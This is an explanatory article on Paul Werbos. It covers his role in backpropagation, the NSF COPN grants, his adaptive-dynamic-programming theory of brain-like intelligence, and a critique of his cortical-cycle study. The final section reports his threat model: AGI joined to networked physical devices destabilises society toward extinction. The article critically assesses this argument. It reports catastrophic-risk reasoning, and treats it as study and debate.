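# Paul Werbos on Brain-Like Intelligence, the Dangers of AGI and the Safeguards Needed

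## Who is Paul Werbos, and what did Werbos contribute to backpropagation?

Paul J. Werbos (born 1947) is an American machine-learning researcher who described backpropagation, the method engineers use to train nearly all neural networks, in his doctoral work at Harvard in the early 1970s. He later spent more than 25 years at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), much of it funding neural-network research, and now argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause human extinction. People listen to this warning partly because Werbos was promoting the mathematics behind today's AI when most of the field saw little use in it, but his claim about extinction needs separate evidence.

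Werbos is one of 55 experts and thought leaders whose views appear in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a study by The Millennium Project, an international futures-research think tank. The Millennium Project defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, rewrite its own code and act on its own to tackle new and complex problems, with strategies at least as good as those people could devise. It defines narrow AI as AI that serves particular purposes, and artificial superintelligence as an AGI that has become independent of humans and developed its own goals.

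### Harvard and after

Werbos earned degrees in economics at Harvard and the London School of Economics before starting a doctorate at Harvard. By then, Werbos was already interested in thinking machines. In *Dr. Paul Werbos*, a Mind Matters News podcast interview with the engineer Robert J. Marks, Werbos traces this interest to a chapter by Marvin Minsky, the MIT pioneer of artificial intelligence. Minsky had suggested that a machine could reach human-like intelligence through reinforcement learning, or learning how to act from rewards. Werbos concluded that such a machine would need a component that learned how the world works, and backpropagation began as the way to train it.

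In 1972 Werbos proposed the whole design to Harvard as a thesis, and the faculty resisted. Most of what is known about this episode comes from Werbos, whose accounts vary. In *Backpropagation Through Time*, a tutorial for engineers, Werbos (1990) called the faculty's doubts about the complicated calculations "legitimate" and presented the proof of the general rule as a response to them. In the harsher podcast version, Yu-Chi Ho, a Harvard control theorist, supposedly said that the algorithm would never work, and the committee asked for a smaller piece of the theory that it could understand. In a 1993 interview, Werbos also recalled the committee reversing itself and objecting that the method was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos placed Ho on a committee in that interview but says in the podcast that Ho was not on the thesis committee.

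Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, ended the deadlock. He had a theory of nationalism and social communication that other graduate students had failed to turn into working mathematics (ten students in the 1993 account, dozens in the podcast). Deutsch argued that Werbos should earn a PhD if his method could do it. Werbos earned the PhD in 1974 with a thesis titled *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*.

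After teaching and a job at the US Department of Energy, Werbos worked at NSF from 1988 to 2015, according to the biography *Paul Werbos* on tosavetheworld.ca. The International Neural Network Society lists Werbos as its president for 1991–1992. In 1995, Werbos received the Neural Network Pioneer Award from IEEE, the world's largest professional body for engineers. The IEEE Neural Networks Council reserved that award for contributions at least fifteen years old, so it honoured work from 1980 or before. Werbos later received the Frank Rosenblatt Award, IEEE's top technical prize in the area (IEEE, 2022).

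### How backpropagation works

A neural network is a large collection of simple calculations. Each unit, or "neuron", takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a smooth curve. In the basic design, the curve is s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights are adjustable and hold everything the network learns.

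Werbos explains training with the example of reading handwritten ZIP codes, which AT&T had already done with a network by 1990. A scanner turns each digit into a grid of 19 by 20 dots, so 380 numbers go in, and four binary digits come out to name the digit. Suppose there are 2,000 examples with known answers. The engineer starts from small random weights, runs the examples through and measures the error, here half the sum of the squared gaps between the network's outputs and the right ones. The next step is to find, for every single weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. This rate is a derivative, and the full list of derivatives, one for each weight, is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

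new weight = old weight − learning rate × derivative

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats until the error settles down.

The difficulty is computing the gradient efficiently. One could nudge a weight, rerun the network and measure the change in error, but a network with 10,000 weights would need 10,000 reruns for one round of adjustments. Minsky once built a learning machine that worked roughly this way, called the "jitters" machine, but it never learned well. By Werbos's account, it estimated one derivative per cycle.

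Backpropagation delivers all the derivatives, exactly, in one backward pass. The theorem underneath it is what Werbos named the chain rule for ordered derivatives. It covers any system in which one can calculate the quantities z1, z2, z3 and so on in a fixed order, each from earlier ones by a smooth formula, until the final result R comes out. The direct effect of z_i on a later quantity z_j is the change in z_j per unit change in z_i when everything else in the formula for z_j stays put. The ordered derivative is the total effect of z_i on R, after one recalculates everything that comes later. With ∂ for direct effects and ∂⁺ for total ones, the rule is:

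∂⁺R/∂z_i = ∂R/∂z_i + Σ (∂⁺R/∂z_j × ∂z_j/∂z_i), summing over every z_j that lies between z_i and R

The total effect of z_i equals its direct effect plus, for each later variable, that variable's total effect times the direct effect of z_i on it.

For example, let z1 = 2, z2 = 3·z1 and z3 = z1·z2, where z3 is the final result. Then z2 is 6 and z3 is 12. The direct effect of z1 on z3 is 6, the value of z2. But z1 also affects z3 through z2. Each unit of z1 adds 3 to z2, and each unit of z2 adds 2 to z3, so this path contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The total effect is therefore 12. Raising z1 to 2.01 confirms this, since z2 becomes 6.03 and z3 becomes 12.1203, a rise of about 12 times the change in z1. Holding z2 fixed at 6 would give only about half that rise and lead to the wrong adjustment to z1.

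The rule also shows why the calculation has to run backwards. The total effect of any variable depends on the total effects of the variables after it, so the calculation starts at the result, where the answer is obvious, and works towards the inputs, reusing each answer. In a neural network, the result is the error. Each unit receives feedback from the later units it feeds, with each contribution multiplied by the connecting weight. The derivative for a weight is then the product of two numbers, the signal entering the connection and the feedback arriving at its other end. Marks told Werbos it still seemed astonishing that these purely local quantities are enough to improve the performance of the whole network.

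Werbos says he got the idea of the backward flow from Sigmund Freud. As Werbos reads him, Freud held that if A causes B, an association forms from A to B, and an emotional charge on B then travels back to A in proportion to the strength of the association. If the association is treated as a weight and the charge as a derivative, this is a fair description of backpropagation. It explains how Werbos, who had no interest in rocket trajectories, arrived at the same mathematics as the people who studied them, though it doesn't prove anything about psychology.

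Backpropagation needs smooth functions, but the standard model of the neuron in the 1960s was a switch, with an output of 1 or 0 and no useful slope. That obstacle now looks minor, but many able people did not see a way around it. Werbos remembers arguing to Minsky that real neurons send volleys of spikes, and that the strength of a volley varies continuously. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron was a 1-or-0 device. Bernard Widrow, who spent years with Marcian Hoff trying to train networks with two layers of switches, said later that they would have given their eye teeth for something like backpropagation.

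The 1990 paper extended the method to networks with memory, whose outputs depend on earlier moments as well as the present one. It treats the time steps as successive layers of one long network, with the same weights at every step. The ordered-derivative rule then applies unchanged, and the derivative for each weight is the sum of its contributions over all the steps. Werbos's paper remains the standard reference for the technique, according to IEEE's online reference article *Backpropagation through time*.

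### Who deserves the credit

Marks introduces Werbos as the inventor of backpropagation. That needs qualifying, because the backward calculation is older than the thesis.

Control engineers developed the calculation behind backpropagation first, in the 1950s and early 1960s, while working out how best to steer rockets and aircraft. They simulated a path forwards, then ran a second set of equations backwards from the end to find how a small change of control at each moment would alter the final cost. The Chess Programming Wiki cites a derivation by Henry J. Kelley in 1960. The recursion is the same in a neural network, with layers in place of moments and weights in place of steering commands. But this work did not offer a way to make a neural network learn, because the engineers were solving a different problem. Some writers credit the method to the control theorists Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi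 Ho, which amuses Werbos because Ho had doubted that it would work.

In 1970, four years before Werbos's thesis, a master's student in Finland named Seppo Linnainmaa described the general algorithm now usually called reverse-mode differentiation. For any computer calculation made up of a chain of arithmetic operations, it finds the derivatives of the last number with respect to all the earlier ones in a single backward pass. Backpropagation is the same algorithm applied to neural networks. Linnainmaa wanted to track how rounding errors accumulate in long computations. His thesis was in Finnish, an English paper followed only in 1976, and hardly anyone cited the original before the 2010s. The thesis has priority for the algorithm, but it had almost no influence on the people who went on to train networks.

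Werbos's 1974 thesis supplied a general theorem and a working demonstration of it, but no trained neural network, though it is often described as the first account of training neural networks by backpropagation. Werbos applied the method to a statistical time-series model, fitted to Deutsch's data to forecast nationalism and political assimilation, after the standard fitting procedure had proved too slow. Werbos told Mind Matters News that the first application anywhere was to econometric models, not neural networks, in a statistics package at MIT, when the method was called "dynamic feedback".

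Two outsiders' recollections fit Werbos's account of having had neural networks in mind all along. The 1972 proposal would settle the question, but Werbos posted the online copy, so readers have to trust Werbos for the date. Minsky told an interviewer that Werbos had indeed thought of the idea, but called it trivial and impractical. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, remembered a young assistant professor bringing him a Harvard dissertation in the spring of 1975 and saying with some enthusiasm that it bore on pattern recognition and learning machines. Kanal let it get buried under other papers and later wondered whether a title that mentioned neural networks would have made any difference. Neither Minsky nor Kanal had a reason to flatter Werbos.

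The network version took much longer to publish. A 1978 paper mentioned dynamic feedback, but the appendix that explained it was cut to meet a page limit, and the algorithm for networks did not appear until 1982. Werbos blames part of the delay on government employers who did not want certain reports published. By then David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, had found the method independently.

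Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in 1986, and theirs was the version that became widely used. Their contribution was to show by experiment that the hidden units, those between input and output, could learn useful features that nobody had designed. They did not cite Werbos, and Rumelhart later said they had not known of the earlier work. He counted at least three independent discoveries, one of them possibly by the Japanese theorist Shun'ichi Amari in the late 1960s. Rumelhart's group acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had also reached the method before the 1986 publication. Werbos wrote in 1990 that the group's book had played a "pivotal role" in the field.

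Werbos gives a more bitter account in the podcast. He says that around 1980 a superior at the Department of Energy decided that this was the right idea from the wrong person and gave the money to Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart's own account begins with a conference in 1979 and an attempt to extend Widrow's rule for single-layer networks. The two accounts are compatible, since Werbos's concerns funding and Rumelhart's concerns the idea, but only Werbos vouches for the funding story.

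IEEE describes Werbos's work more carefully than Marks does. It gave him the Rosenblatt award for the "development" of backpropagation and for contributions to reinforcement learning and time-series analysis. *IEEE Citation for Frank Rosenblatt Award*, a fuller text that Werbos posted on his blog as drpauljohn (2021), places him "among the first researchers" to see how brain-inspired learning could train networks. That seems about right. Linnainmaa has the better claim to the algorithm, and Rumelhart's group did more than anyone to spread it. Werbos proved the rule in a general form, and good evidence indicates that he saw years before most people that it could make a many-layered network learn.

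### NSF and the COPN initiative

Werbos concluded from the years of rejection that it is better to be a funder, because funders decide what gets done. The most ambitious result was an NSF initiative called Cognitive Optimization and Prediction (COPN). It was one of two topics in NSF's *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation 2008* (2007), a call for proposals that gives Werbos's address as the contact for the topic.

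COPN aimed to understand how circuits in vertebrate brains learn to predict events and make good decisions over time, then to turn that understanding into general-purpose algorithms and test them on hard engineering problems. NSF required each team to include a systems engineer as leader, a neuroscientist, and someone with the technology to study neurons or build brain-like chips. It wanted methods that could handle nonconvex problems, in which a search that accepts only small improvements can get stuck on an option that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. Teams could even use the game of Go as a test, provided that their model was general and had a link to biology. The program focused on the part of intelligence that people share with mice, and excluded language, empathy and symbolic reasoning.

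Full proposals were due in April 2008. NSF expected to spend $22 million on about eleven four-year grants across COPN and the other topic, resilient infrastructure. NSF's *FY 2008 Awards Announcement* lists twelve awards, four of them for COPN. If the planned $22 million were split evenly among the twelve, COPN's share would be a little over $7 million, though the call set no separate budget for it.

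The grant that matters most for Werbos's reputation was "Deep learning in the mammalian visual cortex". Andrew Ng of Stanford led it, with Yann LeCun of New York University, Ed Boyden of MIT and Yang Dan of Berkeley. Russell Tedrake's team at MIT and Harvard planned to record from hundreds of living neurons at once and to train them. Francisco Valero-Cuevas of the University of Southern California led a study of how the brain controls the hand. Ganesh Venayagamoorthy, at Missouri University of Science and Technology, planned to have cultures of living neurons predict the behaviour of a simulated power grid, a subject Werbos later returned to.

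Werbos told Marks that the award to Ng and LeCun was "the birth of the deep learning revolution", and according to the biography at tosavetheworld.ca, it led to "the new AI" from 2009. In this account, opponents threatened a lawsuit because the project only reused old algorithms on old problems, Werbos found an exception in the rules, and Ng then took record-breaking results to Sergey Brin at Google.

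NSF documents confirm the basic outline of the story. Ng and LeCun were on the grant, and Werbos was the contact for the topic that funded it. Neurotree, a database of academic careers and grants, dates the award from 2008 to 2014, so the funding was in place while deep learning took off.

The causal claim is much weaker. The award's abstract, available on Grantome, emphasizes biology. It describes the "most transformative" part of the project as a planned set of decisive experiments on whether learning in the visual cortex relies on purely local feedback, and brain-like image processing as "an additional goal". The researchers also planned to draw on the best existing neural networks and recent models of deep learning, so these methods predated the grant. The opponents' complaint, as Werbos reports it, also implies this. A deep network's victory in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest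 won over most computer vision researchers, and that network came from Hinton's group in Toronto, which had no part in the award.

The money plausibly helped Ng and LeCun when neural networks were unfashionable, and some of this help may have reached Google through Ng. Werbos deserves credit for backing them. But his claim that the revolution "all goes back to this grant" rests on his word, and the public record of the grant gives little reason to accept it.

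COPN also matters to Werbos's later arguments because it supplies a different definition of AGI. Writing again as drpauljohn (2023), Werbos proposes in *Artificial General Intelligence AGI* to call a system an AGI if it is a universal learner that masters either prediction or decision-making in the sense of the COPN call. While the Millennium Project compares machines with people, Werbos asks whether a machine can learn to do as well as possible in any environment, and he sets the first serious benchmark at the brain of a mammal. His test requires continued learning but not language, so a fluent chatbot that had stopped learning would fail it.

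## What does Werbos mean by brain-like intelligence?

Werbos uses "brain-like intelligence" to mean the ability to learn, in almost any environment, which actions bring the best results over time. He thinks every mammal's brain works this way, and that engineers can build something similar from three learning networks linked by backpropagation. The engineering is well established, but his claim about brains is a hypothesis, with some recent support from other laboratories and one weak direct test by Werbos.

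### Utility and value

In *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, Werbos starts with how animals choose what to do. The simplest animals may have inborn rules for each situation, while more advanced ones choose actions by their likely results. Intelligence means learning to choose better, which requires a measure of "better". Werbos takes this measure from the mathematician John von Neumann, who used gambles to put numbers on preferences. Suppose someone prefers steak to hamburger and hamburger to nothing. If they would also rather have a guaranteed hamburger than a coin flip between steak and nothing, the hamburger is worth more than half as much to them as the steak.

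The utility function, U, measures how well a system is meeting its built-in goals at each moment. The value function, J, is the total future utility expected from a situation if the system acts well from then on. Pursuing U alone can be disastrous. Werbos (1998), in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, gives the example of a fisherman with a quota to meet. After a small die-off he falls short, so he fishes harder the next month. Each month he does what is best for that month and meets the quota, but this shrinks the stock and he has to fish harder the next month, until no fish remain.

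Richard Bellman's equation of 1953 connects the two functions:

J(x) = max over actions u of [U(x,u) + γ · E J(x′)]

Here x is the current situation, x′ is the next one, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ, which Werbos writes as 1/(1 + r), where r is an interest rate, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is therefore the utility the best action brings now plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to.

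Suppose a mouse can either eat a crumb worth 1 now or walk two steps to food worth 3. With γ = 0.9, the food is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 from where the mouse stands, so it should walk. After one step the food is worth 2.7, and on arrival 3. U stays at zero during the walk while J rises, so the mouse can use J to choose its direction even when U doesn't help. E accounts for risk. If the mouse had only a 40% chance of reaching the food, the walk would be worth about 0.97, so it should eat the crumb.

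People do many things that don't look optimal. Werbos replies that brains only learn an approximation of the best policy, with limited computing power, and that everyone is stuck in some kind of rut. That's reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute by watching behaviour, because any foolish act can be blamed on limited computing power or on a U that nobody has measured. The better test is whether brains contain the circuits that the theory requires.

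### How the system learns

Nobody can calculate J exactly for a world with thousands of variables. Adaptive dynamic programming (ADP) uses networks that learn an approximation of it. The design in Werbos's 1972 thesis proposal has three of them, and at each tick of its clock it works roughly as follows:

1. The model network combines the latest sensory input with memory to estimate the current state of the world.
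2. The action network turns that estimate into an action.
3. The model predicts the state that will follow.
4. The critic network estimates J for the predicted state.
5. Backpropagation runs back from J through the critic, the model and the action network, to find how the action network's weights should change to improve the expected result.

The model learns from its own prediction errors, while the critic learns from the Bellman equation, by comparing its estimate for one moment with the utility received plus γ times its estimate for the next. Suppose the mouse's critic starts with estimates of zero everywhere and corrects them fully each time. On the first trip, it learns that the food's location is worth 3. On the second, its estimate for the spot one step away rises to 2.7, and on the third, its estimate for the starting point rises to 2.43. The mouse has no reason to ignore the crumb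 until then, so it has to make the first trips by chance or exploration.

Werbos calls this method heuristic dynamic programming (HDP) and found that it learns too slowly on problems of even moderate size. One number for a whole situation doesn't show which of a thousand variables made it good or bad. His alternative, dual heuristic programming (DHP), has a critic that learns the derivatives of J, one for each variable. *The Importance of Clipping in Neurocontrol by Direct Gradient Descent* (2013) also says that an HDP critic outputs a single number, while a DHP critic outputs a list as long as the description of the state. Werbos compares the derivatives to prices. For the mouse, one of them would be the future value of one more unit of stored fat. The drawback is that DHP depends on a good model of how each variable now affects each variable later. A third method, globalized DHP, combines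 the two.

Most AI researchers would call all this reinforcement learning, and Werbos treats the two names as near synonyms. His encyclopedia entry *Approximate Dynamic Programming (ADP)* lists the Go-playing program AlphaGo among the field's applications. He describes temporal-difference learning, a basic reinforcement learning technique, as essentially a special case of HDP. *New Developments in Integral Reinforcement Learning Continuous time Optimal Control and Games* (2019), a set of control-theory slides, credits Werbos with four ADP methods and matches one of them to Q-learning, another standard technique. Unlike a basic reinforcement learner, which only receives a reward, Werbos's preferred designs include a model of the world and give the controller the formula for U.

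Werbos shares the credit for these ideas. Bernard Widrow independently built the first working adaptive critic in 1973 and coined the term "critic". Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published a famous version in 1983. Werbos says that Sutton then read a 1987 paper of his, and that their discussions brought dynamic programming into reinforcement learning. They also discussed "dreaming", or training on situations the model simulates, which Sutton developed into a design called Dyna.

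Complete systems with a model and a critic were still rare in 1998. They had done well in simulations of missile interception and of cars hitting patches of ice, but Werbos knew of only one published test on physical equipment.

### Why the mouse comes first

In *From ADP to the Brain*, Werbos (2014) set "Mouse Level Computational Intelligence" as the grand challenge for the century. The goal is a universal learning system that approaches the best policy in any environment at least as well as a mouse's brain can. In about half of the NSF review panels he ran, Werbos asked which proposal would do most to advance that goal.

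Werbos chose the mouse because, by his figure, 99% of the higher parts of the human brain consist of structures that even the smallest mouse has, above all the six-layered neocortex. These structures learn in a similar general-purpose way in both species. Language and symbolic reasoning came later and depend on them. A mouse crossing a field also faces the kind of problem Werbos cares about most. Like the human species, he says, it can't guarantee its survival but can make it more likely.

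Some theorists object that universal learning is impossible because no method can beat all others in every conceivable world. Werbos answers that brains manage some form of it. A learner can do well in general if it assumes that simple rules are more probable than complicated ones. Mathematicians have used this assumption to prove strong results for worlds made of discrete states, and Werbos wants similar proofs for worlds of continuous quantities.

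The roadmap has four levels. A system at the first level, "vector intelligence", treats the world as a list of numbers and assumes nothing about how they are arranged. Even this is hard. Werbos notes that some researchers could not learn a usable J with 30 input variables, while a mouse copes with thousands or perhaps millions.

"Spatial intelligence" adds the use of symmetry. AT&T's ZIP-code reader did this in a small way by training one detector and reusing it across the image, which greatly reduced the number of weights. Werbos wants systems that discover such symmetries themselves. If a red square tends to follow a blue circle on the left side of the visual field, the system should predict the same on the right without learning it again. In a power grid, the system could use one small network for every component of the same type.

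The third level, "temporal intelligence", deals with decisions that have lasting effects. Choosing a college, for example, shapes years of later actions, while moving a muscle is controlled from moment to moment. Werbos proposes modified Bellman equations that handle several time scales at once.

The last level is "creative" intelligence, which deals with nonconvex problems, where a search can get stuck on a hill and miss the mountain beyond it. A good J partly solves this, because J can rise even on the way down into the valley between them. But the critic must first have learned about the mountain from experience or simulation. Some decisions also have no gradual path between the options. *Brain-Like Stochastic Search* (Werbos, 2010) gives the example of Go, where each of the 361 points on the board is in effect a separate peak. The system therefore needs a network that learns to suggest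 promising options, partly at random, for the critic to compare. Werbos later proposed quantum hardware for this task.

In 2014 Werbos expected full mastery of the first level to take another 20 to 25 years or more, and thought people would be lucky to reach the fourth within a century. These dates are for optimal learning machines, which are much harder to build than useful ones. His own list of needs also shows that useful work on the second level had begun before the first was finished.

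### Forward and backward cycles in a rat's cortex

If the cortex learns by backpropagation, signals should run forwards through it to compute outputs and backwards to deliver the derivatives. Werbos thinks a clock in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, makes the two passes alternate. Werbos and Davis (2016) looked for this pattern in real neurons in *Regular Cycles of Forward and Backward Signal Propagation in Prefrontal Cortex*. The idea for the test came from an unpublished remark by Barry Richmond of the US National Institutes of Health. Richmond had noticed a quiet period of 10 to 20 milliseconds, then 40 to 50 milliseconds of normal flow, then 40 to 50 milliseconds in which information seemed to flow backwards.

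Werbos and Davis used other researchers' recordings. They found no clear quiet periods in two datasets, then turned to public recordings from György Buzsáki's laboratory and used one session from one rat. Because the theory holds that the main output cells of the cortex signal in bursts, they kept only spikes within 6 milliseconds of another spike from the same neuron.

They first tried clock cycles of every length from 100 to 200 milliseconds, looking for a 10-millisecond window in each cycle with unusually little firing. Lengths near 154 milliseconds did best, and further measures pointed to 153.4. At that length, the cortical output cells fired 127 spikes in the quiet windows, compared with the 313 expected in windows chosen at random.

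Next, they cut each cycle in half and compared the order in which neurons fired in the two halves. If the second half is another forward pass, it should repeat the order of the first, and if it is a backward pass, it should look more like a mirror image. They measured the error of each hypothesis by counting the adjacent swaps needed to turn the order it predicted into the observed order. If five neurons fire in the order 1-2-3-4-5 and then 5-4-3-2-1, the mirror hypothesis has an error of 0 and the repetition hypothesis an error of 10. At 153.4 milliseconds, the mirror hypothesis had a total error of 292, a third lower than the 439 for repetition.

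This evidence is weaker than it looks. The procedure picks out the quietest window in each stretch of data and compares it with an average one, so even random firing would show a shortfall. A cycle of 154.5 milliseconds also scored 127. A bigger problem is that the mirror hypothesis did best at every cycle length Werbos and Davis tested. They treat this as support for the hypothesis, but an error of half a millisecond in the cycle length adds up to more than three whole cycles over the 1,000 cycles they analysed together. If the mirror pattern came from a real clock, it should fade when the assumed cycle length is wrong.

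A simpler explanation is that neurons fire in clusters, which can produce a mirror image without a backward pass. Suppose neuron A fires from 10 milliseconds before the midpoint of a cycle to 10 after, and neuron B from 40 before to 40 after. On the measure used, B comes before A in the first half and after A in the second. Simulating neurons with no backward pass would show how much of the effect clustering explains, but Werbos and Davis left simulations and formal significance tests to later work.

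The recordings also lacked usable positions for the neurons, so nobody could see signals travel in either direction. At 153.4 milliseconds, the cycle is well above the expected range. Richmond's three periods add up to between 90 and 120 milliseconds, which fits the alpha rhythm that Werbos's theory assigns to the cortex. Werbos and Davis conclude only that the available data do not rule out their kind of model.

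### Can a brain backpropagate?

*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible". *Local processors*, a review of computing in dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals), gives two reasons. First, backpropagation multiplies the feedback to each unit by the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Synapses mostly work in one direction, so a brain would need return connections with matching strengths. Second, the brain would have to carry precise error signals back across many layers without mixing them up with ordinary activity. In networks with memory, the errors must also travel back through time. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of network designs, rates the biological grounding of this version of backpropagation as "None".

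Werbos replies that early critics judged the simple textbook version of backpropagation, and that biologists have since found backward flows. He cites reverse signalling across synapses and work by Nelson Spruston and others on "backpropagation" inside neurons. The process inside neurons shares little more than a name with the algorithm, since it is the neuron's own spike spreading backwards within a single cell. It doesn't show that an error signal passes from one cell to another.

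Other researchers have better answers. Return connections may not need to match exactly. *A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits* describes a model of the cortex whose return weights are random and fixed. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes another model, in which each neuron computes its own error in its dendrites as the difference between excitation from above and inhibition from its neighbours. The model can then adjust the right synapses across several layers.

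The strongest reply is an experiment on mice by Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, published in *Nature* in February 2026. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals* explains that the researchers connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse to a display and a sugary reward. The mouse earned the reward by raising the activity of one group of these neurons and lowering that of the other, so the researchers knew what each neuron ought to do, which is normally impossible. The mice learned the task within a week. The two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites, and when the researchers suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from signals tailored to individual neurons.

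That result supports Werbos on an important point, because a reward signal broadcast to the whole brain could not make one neuron do more and its neighbour do less. But it doesn't support his claim about the clock. An earlier version of the study, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), set out to test "single-phase" learning, in which a neuron handles forward signals and feedback in separate compartments. A brain that works like this doesn't need to alternate between forward and backward passes.

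### Four levels of vertebrate brain

Werbos returned to the subject with David Wack, a brain-imaging researcher at the University at Buffalo. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) sorts brains into four levels: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). The new scale starts where the 2014 levels ended, at the mouse.

In this scheme, rodents learn only from their own experience. Primates can also learn by watching others, because they have mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another act. Humans add neurons that use less energy and more long-range wiring, and can act out past experience for others through gesture and language. Cetaceans have a reorganized cortex without the layer that receives signals from the thalamus in land mammals.

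Werbos and Wack's article builds directly on Werbos's theory, so it isn't independent support, even though the publisher's citation data name only Wack as author. The journal labels it a "Perspective", and it reports no new experiment but takes its numbers from earlier studies. One of these found that the main output neurons of nine of the ten mammal species it examined follow the same rule for packing ion channels, the pores that carry electric current, while human neurons have fewer than the rule predicts. This doesn't show that human neurons have fewer channels in order to save energy for wiring. Werbos and Wack state that explanation as fact in their abstract, but in the body they say only that it may be true.

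The top level has the least support. Pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, roughly twice the human number, but nobody has recorded a cetacean's brain activity during complex behaviour. Werbos and Wack wisely say they rank architectures, not cognition, so the scale can't show that whales are more intelligent than people. They reuse the 2016 result on cortical cycles on the condition that other researchers replicate it, but cite no replication in the ten years since.

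They also write that most current AI replicates the rodent architecture. In 2014 Werbos thought people would be lucky to build full mouse intelligence within a century. These statements are compatible only if today's AI shares the general design of a rodent's brain but doesn't match its ability to learn.

### Consciousness and quantum mind

Werbos connects the neural theory to consciousness through global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) describes consciousness as the product of widespread, highly integrated activity in the cortex and thalamus. As Werbos and Davis read Baars, what we are aware of is the brain's current picture of reality. An ADP system has such a picture too, in its model network's estimate of the state of the world. Werbos and Davis propose that the two are the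 same, and that the picture consists of the bursts that the large output cells of the cortex send at each tick of the clock.

This gives Baars's theory a form that researchers could test on individual neurons. But the rat data are evidence only about the timing of the cycles, not about whether the rat was aware of anything. The mathematics of ADP would also be the same for a machine that felt nothing.

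Werbos also holds views that go well beyond the neural theory and do not follow from the Bellman equation. He believes the human mind includes an "embryonic collective intelligence" that reaches far beyond what can easily be shown in a laboratory, and he wants science to treat inner experience as a source of data alongside experiments and engineering. Werbos and Davis acknowledge that they may disagree about the larger nature of human consciousness, and they place the question "beyond the reach of consensus science at present".

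The case for a quantum mind is just as unsettled. Werbos and Wack point out that neurons use far less energy than artificial hardware, and suggest that quantum effects inside cells might help explain this. They offer no measurement of such effects and call this an empirical question. They also say Werbos's mathematics for quantum learning does not depend on their account of biological brains. A Quantum AGI could therefore work even if brains use no quantum effects, and finding such effects in a neuron would not show that the machine can be built.

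## Why does Werbos think AGI could end humanity?

Werbos thinks that once AGI controls physical devices all over the world, it will make human society so complicated and so sensitive to small mistakes that society will probably collapse. Unlike many people who warn about AI, he thinks the danger comes mainly from the whole network of machines, companies and governments, rather than from one machine turning against its makers. He proposes a more intelligent machine as the remedy.

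His answer to the first question in The Millennium Project's study, about the path from today's AI to AGI, makes the argument in four steps:

1. AI, new hardware and the Internet of Things (IoT), the physical devices that people sense and control over networks, are combining into a system more complicated and more sensitive to small decisions than anything humanity has survived.
2. Changes on this scale usually end in extinction, as in the ecological models of Robert May.
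3. Neither doing nothing nor leaving matters to market competition offers much hope.
4. Humanity therefore has to make better collective decisions, which requires Quantum AGI.

The claims about the IoT and about markets are plausible. But May's models don't show that complex systems usually die out, and nobody has built a Quantum AGI.

### AI joined to the Internet of Things

Werbos's argument predates ChatGPT. His chapter "The New AI", about the risks and opportunities of the Internet of Things, first appeared in *Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Neural Networks and Brain Computing*, edited by Kozma, Alippi and colleagues (2019). Its last section is about information technology for human survival, which he calls "an urgent unmet challenge". In their introduction, Kozma and colleagues present the chapter mostly as an insider's view of the rise of deep learning and don't mention extinction.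 A later version came out in January 2024.

The Internet of Things (IoT) matters because it lets AI errors have physical effects. For example, a mistake by the controller of a power grid can cause a blackout, to which other controllers then react. Werbos (2022), in *Internet requirements for human survival and issues beyond our solar system*, ranks "AGI/IOT" as the worst of four threats to survival, ahead of climate change, misuse of biotechnology and misuse of nuclear technology. He describes autonomous weapons, cyberwar, civil war, unemployment above 70% and economic collapse as symptoms of a deeper instability.

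Werbos's best support for the claim that AGI could end humanity comes from control engineering. In *Tough choices ahead for the human species*, Werbos (2020) recalls a Boeing executive telling him in 1991 that he had to see *Terminator 2*, because his new approaches to missile defence were starting to make it real. Werbos says that, to a control engineer, the film shows what happens when an intelligent controller has "a minor stability problem in one of the equations".

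A small fault can do that. Suppose a controller corrects every error by 190%. An error of 1 becomes an error of 0.9 in the other direction, then 0.81, and the system settles down. If it corrects by 210%, the error grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and after 50 rounds it is 117 times its original size. Werbos found in 1990 that his own DHP method could go wrong even in simple linear problems with several variables, and he worked out how to change it. Werbos (2026), in *Dialogue with world's smartest LLM on what will decide on human extinction*, traces his pessimism to this work. He writes that today's communications networks violate the most essential constraints while controlling ever more powerful means of production and destruction.

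This is a good reason to worry about particular controllers, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is, and Werbos has been vague about that. In 2020 he expected the internet risks to bring death in about a decade, give or take a factor of two, so between 2025 and 2040. *Imminent threat of human global suicide within a decade* (Werbos, 2025) gives a similar date but emphasizes three wars in which new weapons are coming into use, and confusion like that which caused World War I. In the same post he calls subjective probabilities a foundation of rational decision-making but gives none. In April 2026 he said only that the chance of extinction is "much higher than .00001%", a bound so low that almost anyone could accept it.

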